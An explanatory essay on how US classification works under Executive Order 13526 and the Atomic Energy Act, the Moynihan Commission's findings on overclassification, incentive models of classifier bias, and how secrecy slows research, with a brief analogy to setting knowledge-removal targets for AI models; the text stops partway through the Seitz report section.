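# Overclassification and the Costs of Secrecy to Science and Security

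## How classification works and what counts as overclassification

Classification is an official decision to withhold information from people without a security clearance because disclosing it could damage national security. Overclassification means classifying information that needs no protection, or classifying it at too high a level or for too long. Since the 1950s, government commissions and scientists have argued that overclassification slows research, weakens review and leaves the most important secrets less well protected. Whether they are right also matters to AI developers today, because a developer who wants a model to lack hazardous knowledge must decide how broadly to exclude information and how much harmless knowledge to lose as a result.

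In the United States, presidents rather than Congress have written most of the rules on classification. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) traces them from armed forces regulations of 1912, through the first presidential directive, issued by Franklin Roosevelt in 1940, to a 1951 order that let civilian agencies classify too. Orders of 1953, 1972 and 1978 successively narrowed the grounds for secrecy. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order widened them and told officials to err on the side of classification, and Bill Clinton replaced it in 1995.

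The order in force in late 2026 is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009. *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009) gives its full text. The office, which is part of the National Archives and supervises the whole classification system, named 13526 as the governing order in August 2025 in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In September 2026, Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, still linked to the order as the source of the rules. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, met on November 10. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026) mentions no new order, though so short a notice could easily leave one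 out.

### The first decision

Suppose that a naval laboratory measures the greatest distance at which a new sonar can detect a submarine. Somebody has to decide whether that number is secret. Under the order this first decision, called original classification, belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials who hold the power in writing, and it is valid only if four conditions hold together:

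- The person deciding has original classification authority.
- The government owns the information, produced it or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories.
- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The categories are broad and cover military plans and weapons, foreign government information, intelligence activities and codes, foreign relations, the safeguarding of nuclear materials, infrastructure vulnerabilities, weapons of mass destruction, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security." The sonar figure easily fits the first category. The damage is also easy to describe, since a rival navy that knew the distance could keep its submarines just outside it.

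Next the official picks a level. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could cause "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order gives no test for distinguishing serious damage from ordinary damage, and classifiers have long complained about this. Most of them choose Secret. According to *Rethinking Classification*, part of the 1997 report of the Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up to study government secrecy, 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

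Last, the official should choose a date or event that will end the classification, based on how long the information will stay sensitive. If no earlier date is clear, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to twenty-five.

As written, these rules lean towards openness. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one in doubt between two levels must choose the lower. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. But the rule about doubt gives no one outside the government a right to challenge a doubtful decision in court. Another provision allows more secrecy by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if combining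 them reveals something new that meets the tests for classification.

### How the marking spreads

The sonar figure will soon appear in maintenance schedules, budget papers and briefing slides. The people who write those documents do not reassess the damage disclosure could do, but copy the marking from the source or look the subject up in a classification guide, where an original authority lists the secret elements of a subject with a level and duration for each. This is called derivative classification, and the people who do it need training every two years but no original authority. A writer who draws on several classified sources must carry forward the longest duration among them. Writers should also mark which portions of a document are classified, so that forty harmless pages are not treated as Secret because of one Secret number.

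Nearly all classification happens this way. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. These are the latest government-wide figures because the oversight office stopped publishing the counts, which Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributed to the agencies' poor and inconsistent data. The totals are therefore rough, and they don't measure how many decisions were wrong. They do show that an error in an original decision could be repeated many times. If an official writes one line of a classification guide too broadly, the rules require everyone who uses the guide to repeat the mistake.

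The quality of the guides therefore matters, and the little evidence on it is discouraging. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine guides line by line from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found eight deficient. Two lacked a signature or the proper authority, two failed to give a classification level for each element, and one did not properly specify when secrecy should end. The other three gave no specific reasons for classifying, or were so vague that they left the decision to the user. Nine guides from three bodies are a small sample, and a missing signature does not show that the information could safely be released. The last three guides are more worrying, because derivative classifiers are supposed to apply somebody else's judgement and these guides did not provide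 it.

The Pentagon now hopes to automate part of this work. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the deputy secretary of war directed the department on October 5, 2026, to try AI-aided classification tools, with a first limited version due within 180 days. If the trial meets its goals, the department will use the system as its single reference for all original classification decisions. This would change how the department applies the order's tests, but not the tests themselves.

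### Who may see a secret

A person needs three things to see classified information: a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means that somebody in the executive branch has determined that the person requires this particular information to do a lawful government job. A Secret clearance therefore does not give access to everything marked Secret. The Moynihan Commission reported decades of dispute over how far agencies follow the need-to-know rule, and thought that classified computer networks were making it harder to enforce because they put a great deal of material within reach of every cleared user.

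Agencies responded by dividing classified information into compartments, each open only to a named list of people, whatever clearance anybody else holds. Special access programs are the main example, and the intelligence agencies keep many compartments for what they call Sensitive Compartmented Information. Under the order, only a handful of senior officials may create a special access program. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level will not protect it. They must also keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and review each one every year. For the most sensitive programs, an agency may limit outside inspection to one person, the director of the oversight office.

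### How secrecy ends

In the simplest case, information is declassified on the date marked on the document. As a backstop, records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the twenty-fifth year after their creation, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information, including intelligence sources, war plans still in effect and anything that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Most exempt records are then declassified at fifty years, but the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

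Anyone may also request an earlier review of a specific document and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. Officials who already have access may challenge a marking they think is wrong. Leaked information remains classified, even after a newspaper prints it, until an official with the authority declassifies it.

Automatic declassification still involves review. Agencies look for exemptions before the deadline, and a record that contains several agencies' information has to go to each of them. When Obama's order created a National Declassification Center to speed this up, the center inherited a backlog of more than 400 million pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

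### Restricted Data

Nuclear information is governed by a separate law with the opposite default. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this definition is usually called "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official first weighing the damage its disclosure could cause. For example, a new weapon design is classified as soon as a weapons scientist works it out on a blackboard, even if nobody at the Department of Energy has heard of it.

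Information leaves the category only when the Department of Energy decides to remove it. Information that relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons can move into an intermediate class called Formerly Restricted Data, but only if the Department of Defense also agrees. Executive Order 13526 leaves this separate system to the Act. Energy Department officials told the Moynihan Commission that the Act was the basis for 80 to 90 percent of the department's classification decisions.

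If nobody acts, therefore, information stays open under the executive order but secret under the Act. The Act's definition almost entirely determines what is secret, and any harmless fact that falls within it stays secret until someone declassifies it.

### Three ways to classify too much

Overclassification can be an error of scope, of level or of duration, and the sonar will serve to illustrate each.

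An error of scope means classifying information that should be open. For example, the laboratory reasonably classifies the detection distance, but it also classifies its tables of how sound travels through seawater at different temperatures, even though any oceanographer could measure this.

An error of level occurs when information deserves some protection but gets too much. For example, an official marks the sonar's delivery schedule Top Secret when Confidential would have been enough, since a rival who read it would learn only roughly when the first ship will carry the set. Several reformers have proposed merging the levels to make this choice easier, but the Moynihan Commission found no evidence that fewer levels would reduce the amount that officials classify.

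An error of duration keeps properly classified information secret for too long. For example, the detection distance is still Secret fifteen years after the navy scrapped the last of these sonars. Real disputes can be harder to settle. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) pressed for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence on al-Qaeda that presidents received in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The summary was still classified more than two decades later, against the stated wishes of the commission that investigated the attacks.

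People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about how much overclassification there is, because "needs no protection" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a document is overclassified only if it fails the order's test, which is easy to pass because a Confidential marking requires only some damage that an official can describe. On the loose reading, a document is also overclassified when disclosing it would do a little damage but keeping it secret does more, for example by withholding a useful measurement from engineers who need it. The order allows an agency head to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the damage only when considering declassification, and only in "exceptional cases". The Moynihan Commission wanted officials to weigh the costs of secrecy from the first decision onwards, and complained that they gave those costs less weight than the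 benefits. By the commission's standard, an official can overclassify while following every rule in the order.

### The boundary around an AI model's knowledge

A language model learns from very large collections of text and stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a model without a body of knowledge chosen by the developer, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. This body of knowledge is called the removal target. Training a model to refuse requests, by contrast, aims to change what the model will answer rather than what it knows. One removal method, data filtering, deletes or masks chosen text before or during training so that the model does not learn from it. Another, unlearning, changes the weights of a trained model to suppress knowledge it already has. With either method, the developer who sets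 the target is in much the same position as the official who writes a classification guide. A filter applies the developer's judgement to millions of documents, so if the target includes ordinary virology along with the dangerous part, the filter will repeat that error every time.

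## The Moynihan Commission's findings and what became of them

The executive order requires officials to leave information unclassified when they seriously doubt that it needs to be secret, yet repeated official inquiries have concluded that agencies classify too much. The Moynihan Commission's report, sent to the president and Congress in March 1997, is the fullest attempt to explain why.

Congress created the Commission in 1994 and, as Relyea sets out, asked it to review how agencies grant security clearances and to recommend ways to reduce the volume of classified information and "thereby to strengthen the protection of legitimately classified information". The Commission went on to defend the theory behind that second request, that classifying less information helps protect the information that is legitimately classified.

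President Clinton and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose the commission's twelve members. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, was chairman, and Larry Combest, a Texas Republican who led the House Intelligence Committee, was vice chairman. The other members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, Clinton's aide John Podesta, the serving Director of Central Intelligence, John Deutch, and a former head of the agency that runs American spy satellites. Several members had spent years in jobs that required them to keep secrets, so their report is hard to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders. The commission approved all sixteen recommendations unanimously.

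The Commission's central claim, in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), was that "[s]ecrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall." It argued that agencies that classified less could concentrate their limited resources on the secrets whose loss would do the most harm. This argument assumes that agencies classify a good deal that needs no protection, and that doing so weakens the protection of the rest. The Commission's chapter on classification deals mostly with unnecessary classification and its causes.

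### Why officials classify too much

Before classifying information, an official is supposed to ask whether it falls into an eligible category and then whether disclosure could damage national security. The Moynihan Commission found that officials often skip the second question and classify everything in the category. For example, the rules allowed officials to classify information about weapons systems, so they also classified the logistics and administrative support for those systems, even when it was doubtful that disclosure could do damage. The commission attributed this practice partly to Reagan's 1982 order, under which eligible information "shall be classified". Clinton's 1995 order changed "shall" to "may", but by then officials had worked under the old wording for over a decade.

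Intelligence agencies did much the same with "sources and methods". A 1947 law required the Director of Central Intelligence to protect these but did not define them. Agencies sometimes stretched the phrase to cover books, newspapers and public broadcasts, reasoning that even open sources could reveal how analysts process information and reach conclusions.

Clinton's order did require original classifiers to write down why they were classifying something, but they could do this by citing one of the eligible categories, without addressing the damage that disclosure might cause.

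Original classifiers made few of the decisions. Between 1990 and 1995, 94 percent of classification actions were derivative. An estimated three million people in government and industry could mark information as classified, from the newest soldier with a clearance to political appointees. The vast majority had little or no formal training in how to do so, and many did not know the proper procedures or even that they were classifying anything. Only some agencies required them to put their names on what they marked, and most agencies did not rate how well they did it. The Commission reasoned that people have little reason to think hard about whether a marking is justified if nobody can trace it to them.

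The Commission came across examples of overclassification in its own work. One intelligence agency had sent its employees a memorandum about a "family day", when relatives could visit. The memorandum was classified Confidential because the person who signed it was working under cover. Without the signature, it would have been unclassified. Another agency classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the Commission because one word, which had little to do with the topic, revealed a secret relationship. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, they got answers such as "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

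These anecdotes show how such mistakes happen, but not how common they were. With both the memorandum and the agenda, someone classified the whole document to protect a real secret, because that was easier than removing a name or a word.

Some officials admitted to the Commission that they had deliberately classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. Their distrust had some basis, since departments used at least 52 different markings for sensitive but unclassified information, and one agency's staff could not be sure how another's would handle material marked this way.

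A secret can also be an asset to the agency that holds it. Moynihan, in *Chairman's Foreword* (1997), described government as a market in which agencies trade secrets only for other secrets or for access to something else they want. His main example was VENONA, the Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage in the 1940s. The Army and the FBI had some reason to keep the project from the CIA, because the messages showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor. But they did not tell the CIA about it until 1952, even though an American cipher clerk had told the Soviet Union in 1948.

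No one outside the agencies was likely to correct these problems. The Information Security Oversight Office carried out no on-site reviews of classified documents between 1994 and late 1996, and it had only once sent an agency a formal report on abuse of classification. Its director told the Commission that his work amounted to "overseeing agency oversight."

### The classifier's incentive

In most of these cases, the person who decides to classify information bears very little of the resulting harm or expense. The Commission wanted officials to weigh these effects but warned against reducing the decision to complicated formulas. A simple formula still helps show where the incentive goes wrong.

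Let *p* be the chance that releasing a piece of information leads to harm that secrecy would have prevented, and *D* the damage if that happens. Let *C* be the cost of keeping it secret, which includes safes, clearances and later reviews, as well as whatever people without access could have done with the information. For the country as a whole, withholding is worthwhile if

*p* × *D* > *C*

Now suppose that the classifier takes the damage fully into account but bears only a share *s* of the cost. The classifier will withhold the information if

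*p* × *D* > *s* × *C*

If a document has a 1 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm when released, and keeping it secret causes 5, the government should release it, because the expected harm from release is only 1. But a classifier who bears a tenth of the harm from secrecy compares 0.5 with the full expected harm of 1 and marks the document secret, so the country accepts 5 units of harm to avoid an expected 1.

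With the same damage and cost, the country gains from secrecy only when the chance of harm is above 5 percent, but the classifier prefers secrecy whenever it is above 0.5 percent. A sensible and well-meaning classifier will therefore overclassify any information whose chance of harm is between those two figures.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption that the classifier feels all of the damage is a strong one. If the classifier feels only a share *b* of it, the comparison becomes

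*b* × *p* × *D* > *s* × *C*

When *b* equals *s*, the two shares cancel and the classifier decides as the country would want. Classifiers are biased towards secrecy only when they feel a larger share of the damage from release than of the losses from secrecy. This is plausible for most of them, because an employee who releases something harmful may face an investigation, while an engineer who never learns that a useful report exists can't complain about missing it.

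This need not be true of everyone. According to the *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, loyal American officials almost routinely revealed classified information to win policy disputes. Moynihan complained that nobody was punished for disclosures. For such an official, *b* is close to zero, and leaking may bring a personal benefit that the formula leaves out. Junior staff can therefore classify nearly everything while senior officials in the same system leak what suits them.

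Several of the Commission's recommendations would have raised *s*. It wanted classifiers to put their names on documents, give written reasons and have their performance rated partly on how well they classified. It also wanted officials to consider the information's vulnerability, its value to an adversary, the cost of protecting it and the possible public benefit of releasing it. This second recommendation asks officials to consider the full *C*, but does not by itself make them bear any more of it. The Commission accepted that people determined to classify would get around any new definition, but hoped that others would at least think longer before classifying.

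Combest signed the report but distrusted its emphasis. In *Protecting National Security Secrets in a “Culture of Openness”* (1997), he wrote that the two aims in the Commission's title were "divergent at best" and that a system that had to lean one way "should err on the side of secrecy." He agreed that agencies classified too much and kept it secret too long, but he denied that secrecy was a relic of the Cold War, because espionage against the United States had continued and the threats, though perhaps less lethal than the Soviet Union, were multiplying. He also thought the government had a moral duty to informants who risked their lives, and that this duty was at least as important as the public's claim to know.

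Combest was saying that *D* in the formula can be enormous. If the damage in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, the expected damage would be 10, and secrecy would be the right choice even at the full cost of 5. He also gave a reason why officials may underestimate the danger. A hostile intelligence service that sifts through many released documents can find patterns the reviewers missed, including how the United States gathers information and perhaps from whom. Releasing a large collection can therefore do more harm than the sum of the harms the reviewers saw in each document.

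His argument is strong for intelligence files but weak for a notice about family day. The Commission did not dispute it for intelligence files, and insisted in its summary that human sources and similar secrets "must be assiduously protected". The two sides disagreed about the documents in between and how well reviewers can tell which of them are dangerous. For these, Combest preferred slow, selective release, starting with records of historical or political importance, partly because mass declassification would take trained specialists away from intelligence work.

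### Estimates of the surplus and its cost

Published estimates of overclassification in the 1980s and 1990s varied widely. In 1982 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office said that about 5 percent of the documents his staff reviewed clearly did not merit classification. In 1992 the office reviewed nearly 11,000 documents and found that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and another 1.7 percent were questionable. Its director told the Commission in 1996 that the figure was between 5 and 10 percent "at most". The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 1995 that the department's classification process was fundamentally sound.

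In 1985, the staff of two House subcommittees proposed a new classification system under which roughly nine-tenths of what was then classified would no longer qualify. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, estimated that only 10 percent of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets."

The Commission counted roughly 3.6 million classification actions in 1995. An overclassification rate of 1 percent would mean that 36,000 of these were unnecessary, and a rate of 90 percent would mean more than 3.2 million were.

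Much of the gap probably comes from the use of different standards. The oversight office's reviewers checked documents against the existing rules, while the House staff considered which documents would still be classified under a stricter system of their own. McDaniel's figure is harder to assess because it is an experienced official's judgement rather than a count from a sample.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. Blanton (2016), director of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records, favoured the high estimates in testimony to a House committee. He quoted Thomas Kean, the chairman of the commission on the September 11 attacks, who said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. He also noted that the interagency appeals panel had overruled agencies in favour of requesters more than 70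 percent of the time. Both figures deserve weight, but neither comes from a random sample. Kean read about a single subject after the attacks had happened, and people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win.

The Moynihan report's chapter lists McDaniel's 90 percent estimate together with the official figures. It concludes that attempts to measure unnecessary classification precisely "may be futile" and would probably not help anyone understand its causes. The chapter does not support Blanton's statement to the committee that the report gave far more credence to McDaniel's estimate than to the official figures.

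The Commission's central claim, that less secrecy would bring much better protection, depends heavily on how many documents are classified unnecessarily. If the share is only 5 percent, declassifying all of them would leave guards and investigators with almost as much to protect as before. If it is close to 90 percent, the savings could be very large. The Commission could recommend better training without a precise figure, but it needed at least a rough one to support its central claim.

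The Commission put the cost of protecting classified information in 1995 at more than $5.6 billion, with about $2.7 billion spent by government and $2.9 billion by industry. The total omits the CIA's spending, which was secret. The industry figure came from a sample of 23 companies. A 1989 survey of 14 large firms had produced $13.8 billion, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on which companies are surveyed and how. By 2016, according to Blanton, annual costs had passed $16 billion. All of these figures cover protecting and managing secrets. They leave out undetected mistakes and research that was never done, the part of *C* that reformers have usually cared about most.

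The Commission did not conduct its own study of how secrecy affects science. Blanton called the damage to scientific progress a central theme of its report, but the commissioners relied on earlier work for this, chiefly a 1970 Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz. They also left out patent secrecy and export controls, two of the main ways the government restricts research outside its own offices, except where these directly protected government secrets. The report is therefore much better evidence of how officials classify information than of how secrecy affects research.

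### The law that Congress did not pass

The Commission's first recommendation was a law. Apart from nuclear information, it observed, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", and each new president could rewrite the rules. Its draft statute had six sections:

1. Officials could classify information only where there was a demonstrable need to protect it for national security.
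2. The president would set the procedures, publish them and invite public comment.
3. The standards for classifying would weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and significant doubt would mean no classification.
4. Secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency certified a continuing need. It would end after thirty in every case, unless release would demonstrably harm a person or a current government activity.
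5. Nothing in the law would allow agencies to withhold information from Congress.
6. A National Declassification Center would coordinate and oversee declassification.

The third section would have made the biggest change, because under Clinton's order officials considered only the damage from disclosure when they first decided whether to classify information.

In May 1997 Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate, and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic member of the Commission, introduced it in the House for himself and Combest. The bill had unusually broad support, and by March 1998 the Senate leaders of both parties were co-sponsors. In June a Senate committee approved a revised version that would have required written justification for both original and derivative classification decisions. It would have allowed classification only if the expected harm outweighed the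 public interest in disclosure, and barred courts from reviewing that determination. Relyea recorded that July that the bill was awaiting consideration by the full Senate, but it never became law.

The bill drew reasonable objections. Some people argued that Congress would be intruding on the president's power, as commander in chief, to control military secrets. Supporters replied that Congress had already legislated on nuclear information and intelligence sources without constitutional trouble. Relyea also noted that the original bill defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", a phrase broad enough to cover nearly everything officials were already classifying. The committee's ban on judicial review was another weakness, because officials would have had to weigh the public interest but nobody outside the executive branch could have checked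 whether they did.

Some critics of government secrecy doubted that a statute would reduce it. In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets, yet hundreds of millions of pages had piled up awaiting review. The executive branch had declassified 400 million pages in two years under Clinton's order, about a fifth of the backlog, and much of the opposition had come from Congress. In 1997 majorities in both houses voted against revealing the total intelligence budget. Aftergood thought such a Congress might easily write a law that increased secrecy.

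Before the bill existed, Combest had warned that bargaining in Congress might water down any statute until it reformed nothing, and that people would then believe the problem was under control.

### What changed after 1997

An executive order created the National Declassification Center twelve years after the Commission proposed it. Blanton credited the center with releasing the easy material but said it had little power over the agencies. He said a single classified word could still keep a whole document closed and send it back for another review later. The Commission is partly responsible for this weakness because its plan left the agencies in control of what to declassify.

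Agencies also continued to reduce the number of people who could make original classification decisions. That number fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995. According to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), it had fallen to 2,362 by fiscal year 2011, the lowest on record. Original decisions had dropped by 43 percent, and officials had limited 70 percent of them to ten years or less.

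On these measures reform was going well, but the number of derivative decisions rose sharply. Agencies reported 49 million for 2017, compared with about 3.6 million classification actions of every kind in 1995, although the counts are too rough to show that secrecy grew thirteenfold. Some of the increase surely comes from computers, which let an employee reproduce a classified passage in dozens of messages in an afternoon. Still, cutting the number of original classifiers clearly did little to limit the total.

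Congress passed a narrower law in 2010, the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to evaluate how their agencies classified information. The act left the president's order as the source of the classification rules.

In a letter on fiscal year 2018, the Information Security Oversight Office called the overhaul of its data collection "a multi-year project", but the government-wide counts of classification decisions have not resumed. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later reform has reduced the number of decisions, let alone the share that were wrong.

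The Information Security Oversight Office's latest annual report, which its director sent to President Trump in August 2025, resembles the Commission's in places. The office referred to "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" that erode public trust and put national security at risk, in a system that had run largely unchanged for over seventy years. The director wrote that his staff were working with the National Security Council on improvements and would carry out any reforms the president ordered. The office had inspected five agencies that year, which is very few for a system of this size.

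Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Classification Reform for Transparency Act in 2024, whose proposals included a stricter definition of damage to national security. In September 2026, Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged Congress to build on that bill and described the Commission's call for a statute as "largely ignored". Her own proposals go further towards changing incentives. Senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify would pay financial penalties, and employees who successfully challenged a marking could win awards. Each agency would also calculate its annual classification costs and spend an amount equal to 10 percent of them on declassification.

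In the formula, the penalties and the 10 percent charge would both raise *s*, but a new definition of damage would not. The charge has the advantage that nobody needs to decide which documents are overclassified before collecting it. But an agency would pay as much to keep a trivial secret as a real one, and the person marking a slide would not feel the charge unless managers passed the pressure down.

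The Commission had already considered the idea behind the Pentagon's planned trial of AI-aided classification. In the 1990s several agencies were building programs to quantify the damage from disclosure and make the decision for the classifier. The Commission doubted that software could remove the subjective part of the judgement, and preferred tools that led people through the decision one step at a time. The National Security Council had such a tool for e-mail, which would not let staff send or print a message until they had certified whether it needed classification. A former official credited it with helping to reduce the amount the council classified. That is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because even a few seconds of extra effort puts more of the burden of secrecy on the classifier. Software that supplies a marking automatically could have the opposite effect by making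 classification effortless.

Without a statute, a president can also loosen secrecy as abruptly as tighten it. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Trump had given Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, very wide freedom to release secrets. A former official warned that careless declassification could expose the government's hacking tools, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. Combest feared something similar in 1997, although he expected the danger to come from a rush towards openness rather than from one official's discretion.

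## How secrecy slows research

In 1957, forty years before the Moynihan Commission reported, the Wright Commission warned that overclassification "retards scientific and technological progress" and so tends to deprive the country of lead time, the period in which it has a technique that its rivals lack. Congress had set up the commission in 1955 under Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. As Moynihan recounted in his foreword, the Wright Commission also wanted to punish people outside the government, including journalists, who knowingly disclosed classified information. Its willingness to defend secrets makes its warning about science more credible, but the warning is a judgement rather than a measurement.

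The idea of lead time helps to show what secrecy has to achieve. Let *H* be the year in which a country will finish a new weapon and *R* the year in which its rival will finish the same thing, so that the lead is *R* − *H*. If secrecy delays the rival by *r* years and the country's own scientists by *h* years, the lead becomes

(*R* + *r*) − (*H* + *h*) = (*R* − *H*) + (*r* − *h*)

Secrecy lengthens a country's lead only if it delays the rival more than it delays the country's own research. Suppose a country is two years ahead and keeps a discovery secret. This delays the rival by a year, but it delays the country's own engineers by eighteen months because most of them never hear of the discovery. The lead would shrink from two years to eighteen months.

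The formula leaves out civilian uses, which secrecy also delays. It also assumes that the rival will eventually make the discovery. Secrecy looks much better against a small group that could never make the discovery itself, because it might keep the discovery from that group permanently. Most of the scientists who complained about secrecy after 1945 were thinking of the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists of its own.

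### Where the delay comes from

Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, written for the people who classify information at the Energy Department and its contractors, explains in detail how secrecy delays research. The simplest cause is duplication. If one laboratory finds that an alloy cracks under heat and classifies the result, a second laboratory may spend a year finding the same thing. The country pays for the work twice and loses whatever else the second laboratory would have done that year. One purpose of classification, Quist points out, is to force adversaries to repeat work, but it has the same effect on friendly laboratories.

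Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can build on a result. Nobody can predict who will take the next step in a field, or even which field it will come from. Quist's examples include the use of X-rays to treat cancer and the long line of work that led from Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs to long-distance communication. An official who restricts a finding to the people who obviously need it can't know who else would have built on it.

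Secrecy also hinders the scientists who have access to classified work. In open laboratories, a well-connected scientist often picks up news from outside and passes it on to colleagues in conversation, but in classified fields information travels mostly in written reports. The need-to-know rule can stop two cleared scientists in the same organisation from discussing a problem. Scientists in classified fields also have fewer critics, which makes their errors harder to catch.

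Some able scientists avoid secret work altogether. Researchers work partly for the respect of their peers, and they can't earn much of it with results they aren't allowed to publish. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program after the war, complained in 1949 that many scientists thought joining it would confine them to classified work. Yet some evidently found secret work attractive enough to accept the rules, since the commission's chairman in the 1950s, Lewis Strauss, claimed that the best scientists would leave the weapons laboratories if nuclear testing stopped. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher hesitated to join the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos for a different reason: they thought a military environment was bad for research.

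Finally, secrecy raises the cost of a project and keeps its products off the market. Quist cites an estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, though he warns that nobody has measured the indirect costs well.

All of these effects increase *h*. Critics of secrecy also argue that *r* is often small, because scientists at the frontier of a field tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. In March and April 1939, three groups in three countries independently measured roughly how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, the number that determines whether a chain reaction is possible. By the end of 1940, groups in six countries were studying uranium, most of them with weapons in mind. Hiding a basic finding from such rivals might have gained a few months. Quist accepts that a few months can matter in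 wartime, and thinks American physicists were right to stop publishing some of their fission results.

The balance between secrecy's benefits and harms also depends on how far ahead one looks. In 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised on which of the Manhattan Project's secrets to release. It thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" over a longer period, perhaps twenty years. These judgments are consistent if secrecy delays a rival only in the early years, while the losses at home continue to accumulate as scientists fail to build on work they have never seen.

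### The Seitz report

The most influential expert statement of this case came from the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology. Late in 1969 the board set up a Task Force on Secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Nearly everyone involved had long experience of secret work. The nine members included Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate; Marshall Rosenbluth, a leading fusion theorist; and Gerald Tape, the board's chairman. They consulted senior Pentagon officials, the director of one of the two nuclear weapons laboratories, the admirals in charge of naval reactors and submarine missiles, and the physicists Luis Alvarez and Eugene Wigner.

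They worked mostly by discussion. They were short of time and staff, so they examined how classification worked in detail in only a few cases, and they did not study what security cost. They concluded that the Pentagon's system needed "major surgery" and that the volume of classified scientific and technical information "could profitably be decreased by perhaps as much as 90 percent", partly by classifying less and partly by keeping information secret for a shorter time. The 90 percent figure was an opinion about technical information only, so it doesn't support the similar estimates others later made for all classified documents.

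The task force also guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for about five years on average, because rivals might discover it independently, steal it or learn it in some other way. It advised the Pentagon not to count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one year. As evidence it cited the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China had developed without much delay although both the United States and the Soviet Union had gone to great lengths to protect the technology. At the time, the Pentagon released much of its Top Secret technical information only after twelve years. The task force wanted every document to carry an automatic release date, generally one to five years away, that officials could postpone only on clear evidence that circumstances had changed.

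The task force's most useful advice was to leave research and most early development open, and to protect the detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques that come near design and production. In the terms used above, a scientific principle has a small *r*, because capable rivals will find it for themselves, and a large *h*, because many people at home could build on it. A technique for making a reliable component has a large *r*, because rivals may need years of trial and error to reproduce it, and a small *h*, because few people outside the factory have any use for it. Secrecy about such details also matters most just before a weapon enters service, when a lead is about to become valuable. Afterwards, so many people know how the weapon works that the task force thought officials could often relax the rules, except for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

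The Pentagon already left nearly all basic research open, so the biggest change would have been in exploratory development, where engineers test whether a new idea can be made to work. The task force also thought the Confidential level was probably useless for most research, because it stopped information from spreading normally without doing much to prevent leaks. It was more worried about special access. It examined one such program, Eighth Card, and concluded that officials should never have imposed the extra restrictions, since these reduced the number of capable people who could contribute.

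A few members of the task force thought the United States would gain from complete openness in all matters, even if no other country followed. The group as a whole decided this was impractical, and listed areas where it expected secrecy to continue, including negotiations, operational plans and intelligence sources.

To show that openness speeds up technology, the task force gave three cases:

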